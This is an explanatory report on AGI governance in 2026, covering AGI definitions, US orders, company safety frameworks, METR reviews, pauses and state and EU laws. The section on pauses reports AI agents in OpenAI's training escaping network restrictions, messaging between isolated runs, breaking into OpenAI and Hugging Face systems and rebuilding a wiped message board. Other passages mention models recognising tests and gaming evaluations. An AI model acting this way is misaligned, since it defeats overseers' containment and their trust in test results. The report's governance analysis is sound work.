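# Governing AGI: How Safety Frameworks, Law, Democratic Oversight and National Security Fit Together

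## What are the parts of an AGI governance regime?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. Governing it means deciding who may build such systems, who tests them and for which dangers, who may use them, and who can order a halt. No country has a single authority that does all of this. In the United States, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters, governance has four parts: the developers' own safety frameworks (published rules for testing models and acting on the results); public law; oversight by legislatures, courts and citizens; and the powers of defence and security agencies.

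Together these make up a regime, a term from international relations for the rules, institutions and accepted practice of a field. Practice matters here as much as rules do. For example, federal testing of unreleased AI models rests on voluntary agreements rather than statute, yet Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have all signed one, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

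### What counts as AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), traces the term "AGI" to Mark Gubrud, who wrote in 1997 of systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Several definitions are now in use, and the same machine could count as AGI under one but not another.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it in psychological terms, as an AI with the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. The paper splits cognition into ten domains, such as reasoning and working memory, gives each a weight of 10%, and adapts the tests that psychologists use on people. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025,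 scored 57%. Newer models have overtaken both. GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories, and a system with that gap could score at most 90%, even if it were perfect at everything else.

Burnell and colleagues prefer to score an AI system separately on each of ten mental faculties rather than give it a single total. They propose to give the same unseen tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then place the system within the human range on each faculty. One standard is to beat the median person on all ten, and a far harder one is to reach the 99th percentile on all ten.

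An AI system might do most office work unsupervised, and better than people do, but remember nothing from one week to the next. It could meet OpenAI's definition, but it would fail the test that Hendrycks and colleagues set. Another system might equal an educated adult in every domain but act only when prompted. OpenAI's definition would exclude it because it isn't autonomous. It is less clear whether the psychological definition would include it, because *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this definition doesn't state whether prompted performance is enough. Some researchers reject comparison with humans altogether. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and that the term "cognitive tasks" leaves out physical ones such as locomotion.

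US law has not settled what AGI means. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to plan for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The provision defines "artificial intelligence" by reference to an earlier act but leaves AGI undefined (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, 2025). In September 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and gave the White House science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). In recent federal documents, "SI" therefore means AI of any kind rather than a machine cleverer than people.

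A legal duty that began "when AGI arrives" would therefore begin at a moment nobody could agree on. Working rules need narrower triggers.

### Frontier models and the pressure of 2026

Most such rules concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Because the frontier moves, rule-makers have to define it by something measurable. Some laws use the amount of computation that went into training. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, uses ability instead. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber abilities pass a threshold set by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), using a classified benchmark. A model with world-leading abilities in biology could therefore fall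 outside the definition if its cyber abilities were below the threshold.

Trump's order addresses cyber ability first because the danger there is already concrete. He told agencies to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. Developers also describe other risks. OpenAI's policy proposal *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists biological misuse and autonomy alongside cyber offence. In September, after alarming reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

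Few companies can build such models. In the United States, they are roughly the five with federal testing agreements. The worldwide count is higher, since the government's testers have also assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Having so few developers makes oversight easier, because there are fewer companies to inspect, but it also leaves a great deal to the judgement of a handful of executives.

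AI has also begun to speed up AI research itself. Bengio's *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* describes why this matters. Training a model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and once training ends, the same chips can run many copies of the model at once. If one copy could match the best few researchers in a laboratory, the developer would have the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of extra staff. Bengio was describing a possibility, but in June 2026 OpenAI reported "early signs" that today's systems are speeding up AI research, and added that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure this. If a legislature spends two years on a bill, the bill may describe models that are several generations old by the time it passes.

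### The main institutions

In the United States, Congress writes federal law, sets agencies' budgets and can summon officials to testify. The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced technology and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's civilian body for testing advanced AI. Since the September order, its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of the year's documents use the older name. According to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from its parent institute, NIST, the center leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattack and chemical weapons, but it also represents the country abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

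CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, ABC News reported in November. It had no permanent director at that point, and two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political staff could soften CAISI's findings. Others expect closeness to the president to bring CAISI prominence and perhaps money.

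The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, buys and uses AI for the armed forces. It includes the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks. The NSA's AI Security Center has the job of writing guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, as Lawfare noted. In the White House, a new "Super Intelligence Force" coordinates policy across these bodies.

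The European Union divides the work differently. Its Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, pass laws such as the AI Act, and the AI Office inside the European Commission supervises general-purpose models. National security remains with the member states, so the EU has no equivalent of the Pentagon or the NSA, and the AI Act does not cover military uses. Britain's system is more like that of the United States. Parliament legislates, and the AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tests models in partnership with developers. The signals-intelligence agency GCHQ handles cyber defence through its National Cyber Security Centre, and the Ministry of Defence runs military AI.

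### The four parts compared

The parts of an AGI governance regime differ in who decides, what evidence they use, how the decision is enforced, and how it can be undone. The descriptions below cover the usual American case.

| Part | Who decides | Evidence | Enforcement | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Executives and boards | The company's own tests; outside evaluators it invites | Internal controls; reputation; the state, where a law makes promises binding | The company rewrites the framework |
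| Law | Legislatures make rules; regulators and courts apply them | Hearings, company reports, audits, incident reports | Fines and court orders | Amendment, repeal or a court ruling |
| Democratic oversight | Elected legislators, judges, public auditors, voters | Testimony, published records, closed briefings, whistleblowers | Subpoenas, budget cuts, rulings, elections | A new vote, an appeal, the next election |
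| National-security policy | The president and agency heads | Intelligence and classified tests | Contracts, export licences, exclusion from government systems | A new order, an act of Congress or a court ruling |

Company frameworks have an advantage in speed and knowledge, because the people who write them have direct access to the model and can change a rule in a week. But a company under commercial pressure can loosen a rule just as quickly. OpenAI holds that decisions about the pace of AI should not rest with "any one lab, company, or special interest group", though its proposal gives up less control than that suggests. It would require government tests before the most capable models go on sale but leave the decision to release with the developer, and it would have federal law override state laws on the same risks.

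Law is slower than a safety framework but, unlike a framework, it lets an outsider go to court to make a company comply. An executive order is weaker than a statute in this respect. It directs the president's own agencies, and Executive Order 14409 disclaims any right that a private party could enforce. The order's frontier-model section also cannot be read as authorizing licensing, which would require developers to get official permission before releasing a model. The order instead offers a voluntary arrangement in which developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

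Security agencies have knowledge that no company has, including intelligence about what foreign governments are attempting. They also have tools that don't require a licensing law, because a government can refuse to buy a product or attach conditions to the purchase. In June 2026 Trump signed a national-security memorandum on military AI. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no outside entity can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify AI that American forces depend on. The military reason is that a commander cannot rely on software that a supplier may switch off mid-operation. But this rule would conflict with the supplier's own framework if the supplier discovered a dangerous fault and the framework called for withdrawing the model, and somebody would have to decide which rule takes priority.

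All four parts rely on the developer for evidence. Burnell and colleagues rightly want outsiders to audit both test questions and results, but outsiders can audit only what a company lets them reach. The table's last column covers decisions but not their consequences. If a developer publishes a model's weights and regrets it the next day, other people will already have copies.

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) gives a reason not to hand everything to whichever part of the regime works fastest. It draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which state and society are each strong enough to restrain the other. AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government with automated officials could watch and control everyone, or private groups with AGI could grow so capable that the state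 loses its authority over them. Relying on security agencies alone risks excessive state control, while relying on company rules alone risks the loss of state authority.

### Civilian control, democratic oversight and regulation

Civilian control of the military, democratic oversight and regulation by a civilian agency are different things, though people often conflate them, perhaps because all three sound like the opposite of military rule. Civilian control of the military means that elected or appointed civilians, rather than officers, make the final decisions on armed force and related technology. Democratic oversight is the power of citizens, through legislatures, courts and other public bodies, to learn of decisions, question them and change them. In regulation by a civilian agency, a public body outside the armed forces sets binding rules for companies, checks whether they comply and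 penalises them if they don't.

Suppose a civilian defence minister signs a secret order that lets the air force use a frontier model to choose targets, without telling parliament. Civilian control is intact, because a civilian decided and the officers obeyed, but democratic oversight has failed, because nobody outside the ministry can challenge an order they have never heard of. Regulation is not involved, since the order binds no company. If the minister had briefed a closed committee of legislators with the power to cut off funding, there would be some democratic oversight, though it would be weak.

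Bengio's essay warns of a "self-coup", in which a leader already in office uses very powerful AI to escape the limits on that office. Such a leader may well be a civilian, in which case civilian control offers no protection. Bengio therefore asks for checks that stop any single person, company or government from using the technology for its own benefit.

A civilian agency need not be a regulator. The US road-safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards that manufacturers must meet. CAISI is also civilian, but it tests models by agreement and sets no binding standards. It is still subject to democratic oversight. ABC News reported that members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on how safely certain AI systems performed.

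The Pentagon's planning committee on AGI, which Congress created in the 2026 defence act, mixes the categories in another way. The deputy secretary, a civilian, co-chairs it with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a military officer. The deputy secretary must send the committee's findings to Congress by January 31, 2027, and publish everything outside a classified annex.

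## What do companies' safety frameworks bind them to?

A developer's safety framework applies to a model before any other part of the regime does. The company can test a model during training, and its staff may use it for research well before a customer or government agency sees it. How much the framework constrains the company in those months depends on its wording and on who may interpret or rewrite it.

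### From a named risk to a published decision

The leading developers' frameworks follow roughly the same steps. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective July 8) first names a risk, such as someone using the company's Claude models to make a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. For this risk, the threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

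Companies then test what the model can do and match their safeguards to the results. For this threshold, Anthropic promises to use filters that are hard to trick, set up access controls for trusted users who need exemptions, reward outsiders who get around the filters, and protect the model's weights against theft. Other thresholds cover novel chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage the work people trust them with, and the automation of research.

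Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may build or deploy. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to guard the company's public mission. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with some passages removed.

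The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement, and sets two levels for each. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decisions. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. Its September 2025 version added a threshold for harmful manipulation of people's beliefs.

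All three companies now make some use of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's older policies worked more like a checklist of controls for each "AI Safety Level". The company later found such lists too rigid for future models and now asks what argument a developer should be able to make.

The section on misalignment in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is an example of such an argument. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. The section rests on eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and the second is that the misalignment Anthropic already knows about is expected to do little harm. A third is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that runs through all their behaviour without the company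 knowing. Later claims concern what would happen if the earlier ones were wrong, and whether monitoring would detect the damage.

This layout lets a critic attack one claim and see how much of the conclusion depends on it, but it doesn't settle how good the argument has to be. Anthropic concedes in its policy that developers may hold very different views of what counts as good risk assessment. The August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise when they are being tested more often than the company believes, which would weaken several claims at once. The report also includes Claude's own review of the assessment.

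### What changed in 2026

In the first version of its policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Version 3.0, dated February 24, 2026, replaced that commitment.

Anthropic split its policy in two because it saw a collective action problem. It reasoned that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If only the careful ones stop, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The policy's main table has one column for what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and another for what the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

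An appendix still contains some conditional commitments to delay. Anthropic will delay if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up. It will also delay, if necessary, to match its competitors' safety measures once it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. The first condition will seldom hold. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Amodei, 2026). The second depends on information about competitors that Anthropic admits it will often lack.

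The remaining binding commitments in Anthropic's framework mostly concern procedure and disclosure rather than particular decisions. The company must publish Risk Reports, disclose the existence of each redaction, and show the full text to at least 200 employees. Staff can report breaches anonymously. Roughly once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. Anthropic describes its published safety goals as "not hard commitments".

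The company issued four more versions by July. In April the Trust gained the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. All staff with regular clearance had been entitled to a fully unredacted report. The July revision narrowed that group but also required the company to tell the public about redactions. The company also rewrote its threshold for automated research for the second time since February.

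According to Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company finished a round of tests in 2024 three days after its three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic explained that rushed tests are worse tests, which may well be right. Still, the company could set itself a new deadline after missing the old one, without the approval an outside regulator would have had to give.

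According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company introduced safety cases in 2026 and now requires one review before staff can use a research model and another before the public can. Internal deployment matters because a model that writes a laboratory's code could do damage there without reaching a customer. In September 2025, Google DeepMind had already extended its safety-case reviews to large internal deployments of models that can accelerate AI research.

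### Anthropic crosses a threshold

A framework is tested hardest when a model reaches one of its thresholds. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated research, which exists because AI that speeds up AI research could make all the other dangers arrive sooner.

There are two ways to meet it. One is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", for which the company must "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress it would otherwise see, automation must plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

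In Anthropic's example of doubling, a developer in an ordinary year triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its methods, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a developer that achieves an 81-fold gain in one year has doubled its rate of progress. Making each researcher twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate, because computing power and other inputs also limit it.

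In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but added that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. In the public edition of its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic expressed more doubt in the unpublished edition, where its best estimate was slightly under two but it conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

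On November 10, Anthropic stated in its amended S-1 filing, a disclosure document for investors, that it had met the threshold. It said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, rather than on observations of current ones.

The policy does not call for a halt, so none followed automatically. The firmest consequence is an outside review. If Anthropic concludes that a model crosses this threshold, the model counts as "highly capable". Any Risk Report that covers it must then go to at least one independent reviewer if the public version leaves out important evidence. The finding in the filing rests on expectations, so it isn't clear which existing model, if any, now counts as highly capable.

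Anthropic's own plan at this level also includes ambitious security research and a central log of all critical AI development, which it will search for signs of sabotage by people or AI. The industry-wide column goes much further and would require security strong enough to resist well-resourced state hackers and controls that even a company's chief executive could not bypass. Anthropic recommends these measures to the whole industry, itself included, but does not promise to have them in place before it trains a more capable model.

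### What an outside reviewer could see

The most detailed outside check on these judgements has come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models. It had already run a pilot study of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In May, METR (2026) reviewed the conclusion about automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found it inadequately supported. One problem was a staff survey about how much the models helped, which METR criticised for its sample size and the framing of its questions, among other things.

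METR had very different access for its next two reviews. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any passage, but it did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July.

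Jurkovic and colleagues attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a rise in risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If the models are safe because their capabilities are limited, that protection will weaken as models become more capable.

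For the second review, METR had people inside the company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the terms. Between August and October, a small team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on staffing, computing power and the performance of released and unreleased models. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or the unreleased models. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, which it needed for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

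METR published the result on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though it was quite uncertain about that figure. Growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

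The estimate depends on the method. The main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but including models from other developers lowered it to 1.4, and other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's threshold is 2, in the middle of that range, so whether it has been crossed depends on which analysis is believed. Under the policy, Anthropic makes that decision.

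A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), applied these findings to the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the review influenced the announcement.

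Readers cannot check much of this for themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since publishing ways to accelerate AI research would defeat the purpose of studying the danger. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it stated its main conclusions freely. The public therefore has to trust METR, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic alone.

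### The pauses

A company can also stop without any rule that tells it to. Developers did so three times in the second half of 2026.

OpenAI's pauses came after containment failed. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) retells the findings of a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got past network restrictions, passed messages between runs that were meant to be separate, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. When OpenAI wiped the agents' message board and restarted the tests, the agents built another within days.

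On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, August 2026). On September 20 it stopped a longer list of activities after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Until October 1 it neither trained nor evaluated its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's changes: frontier training now runs without live internet access, its strongest models continually probe the containment for gaps, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

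Anthropic's delay had a different origin. In September its chief executive called for the industry to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up with capabilities (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On November 30 he announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The delay, of at least six weeks, moved the start from November to January and was meant to give the company time to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei stressed that no incident prompted the decision and called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

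Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). In their model, nearly all of the lost time is made up elsewhere. The forecast could be well off, but the direction is plausible because Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay and can use any better methods it found in the later training run.

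If six weeks of work leave the weights better protected when training starts, the delay is useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. But by this estimate, it did very little to slow AI down. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take a slowdown of many years, and favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international agreement. Amodei thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable. A large part of their dispute is whether rivals would slow down too.

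The three pauses show that executives can stop expensive work and sometimes will. They are weaker evidence about frameworks, because the executives relied on their own judgement. OpenAI stopped after its containment had failed. Anthropic's policy allowed it to pause whenever it saw fit, but also to start training in November as planned.

### Rules without a public mandate

Critics also object to how much control companies have over the rules. A company writes its own framework, decides whether its model has crossed a threshold, chooses what the public may read, and can amend the text if it becomes inconvenient. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. None of these people were elected to decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, yet a mistake would harm millions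 of people who have never used the product.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) turns this objection into a set of tests. The paper examines six existing or model arrangements for governing AI, from the oversight of sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of frontier laboratories. It rates each arrangement as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six criteria: legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility (whether outsiders can correct or halt the system), non-domination (whether affected people can contest decisions), subsidiarity (whether authority sits at the right level) and resilience.

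Rost describes the laboratories' commitments as the weakest of the six institutional designs, and finds that legitimacy and non-domination are under strain more consistently across the whole sample than corrigibility and resilience. A framework like Anthropic's falls short of the accountability test, which requires that outsiders be able to see what the company does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences. METR's reviews provide some of the first two but none of the third, since METR can publish its disagreement but cannot delay a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues reach the same conclusion about outside evaluators at most laboratories.

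These ratings deserve some caution. Rost is the only rater, and acknowledges that six cases cannot show whether governance weakens because AI becomes more capable or because companies designed weak rules for themselves. The paper also argues that disclosure would overcome the secrecy around simple systems, which comes from trade secrets, but not the secrecy around frontier models, which may game their own evaluations. Anthropic's redactions do not fit this distinction well. Anthropic is one of the most advanced developers in the world, yet much of what METR could not publish was confidential business information, and a public body with a right to see it could remove part of that obstacle.

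Defenders of frameworks can accept most of these criticisms and still think frameworks indispensable. In 2023 there was hardly any law on catastrophic risk from AI, and a company that waited for legislation would have had no rules. Frameworks are also easier to correct than statutes. Anthropic revised its policy five times in less than five months of 2026, partly because it had found that its definition of accelerated research did not capture what it meant. If a legislature had put the February wording into a statute, that wording might still be in force.

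Frameworks also give lawmakers a basis for legislation. GovAI names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws that built on them. Rosenbacke and colleagues studied fifty older mechanisms of control, such as football referees and the cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota assembly line, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. Banking supervision began as an agreement among banks, and statute later made it binding.

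That history supports frameworks as a first stage. It gives less reason to rely on them once the stakes are high, because companies can drop a commitment as quickly as they can correct a bad definition, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its promise to pause. Anthropic itself writes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough.

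Anthropic's newest rule for itself is much weaker than the one it thinks every company should have to follow. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, notes that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. A company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead, but a law would make its American competitors wait too.

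## What do the laws already in force require?

The main laws on frontier AI mostly require a company to have a safety framework and follow it, but none makes a company wait before it uses a new model to build the next one. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required companies to have and follow a framework since January 1, 2026. The European Union's AI Act has put duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are law but do not take effect until January 1, 2027.

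### California turns a promise into a duty

SB 53 is a scaled-back successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), legislators addressed opponents' concerns by dropping independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

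The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

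A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that covers ten subjects, including how it sets capability thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and manages the dangers of internal deployment. With each new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

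The requirement that developers comply with their own frameworks makes the biggest difference. A company that ignored its framework in 2024 risked embarrassment, but since January, California's Attorney General has been able to sue it for up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith, and it protects safety staff who report dangers.

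"Catastrophic risk" here means the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Harm that builds up over many small incidents does not count, however large the total.

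Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. This applies to smaller frontier developers too, but the clause on fines covers only large ones. A start-up with little revenue and a very large training run would therefore have legal duties but wouldn't face the law's fines for neglecting them.

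### New York and Illinois add to it

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes the governor's complaint that the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended text closely follows California's, including in its definition of catastrophic risk.

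The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident once it has good reason to believe one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules and require more disclosure. The large developers pay for this office, and a company needs its agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months.

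New York also bars large developers from building or running a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts. This is closer to registration than licensing, because the office that receives the statement does not judge whether the model is safe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

Illinois has gone furthest of the three states. It is the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. It bars the auditor and the company from holding a financial interest in each other, and the company cannot make the fee depend on the result. The company must publish the auditor's report, with redactions,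 within 30 days of receiving it. The audits begin in 2028.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵, or the Commission designates the model |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
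| What the company publishes | Framework; report with each new frontier model | Framework; report with each new frontier model | Framework; model reports; redacted audit | Summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of safety documents where needed |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
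| Outside check | Company describes its use of outside assessors | Company describes its use of outside assessors | Annual audit of compliance | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services | Attorney General; state emergency agency | European Commission, through its AI Office |

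State laws can affect how developers act well beyond state borders. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026, Capitol News Illinois), and a developer is unlikely to write a separate framework for each. A federal law could override all three state laws.

### Where Europe goes further

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. California, by contrast, requires a company to describe how it approaches such matters.

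The Act gives little detail on how to comply, so independent experts drew up a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. A company can follow the Code or show in another way that it meets the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

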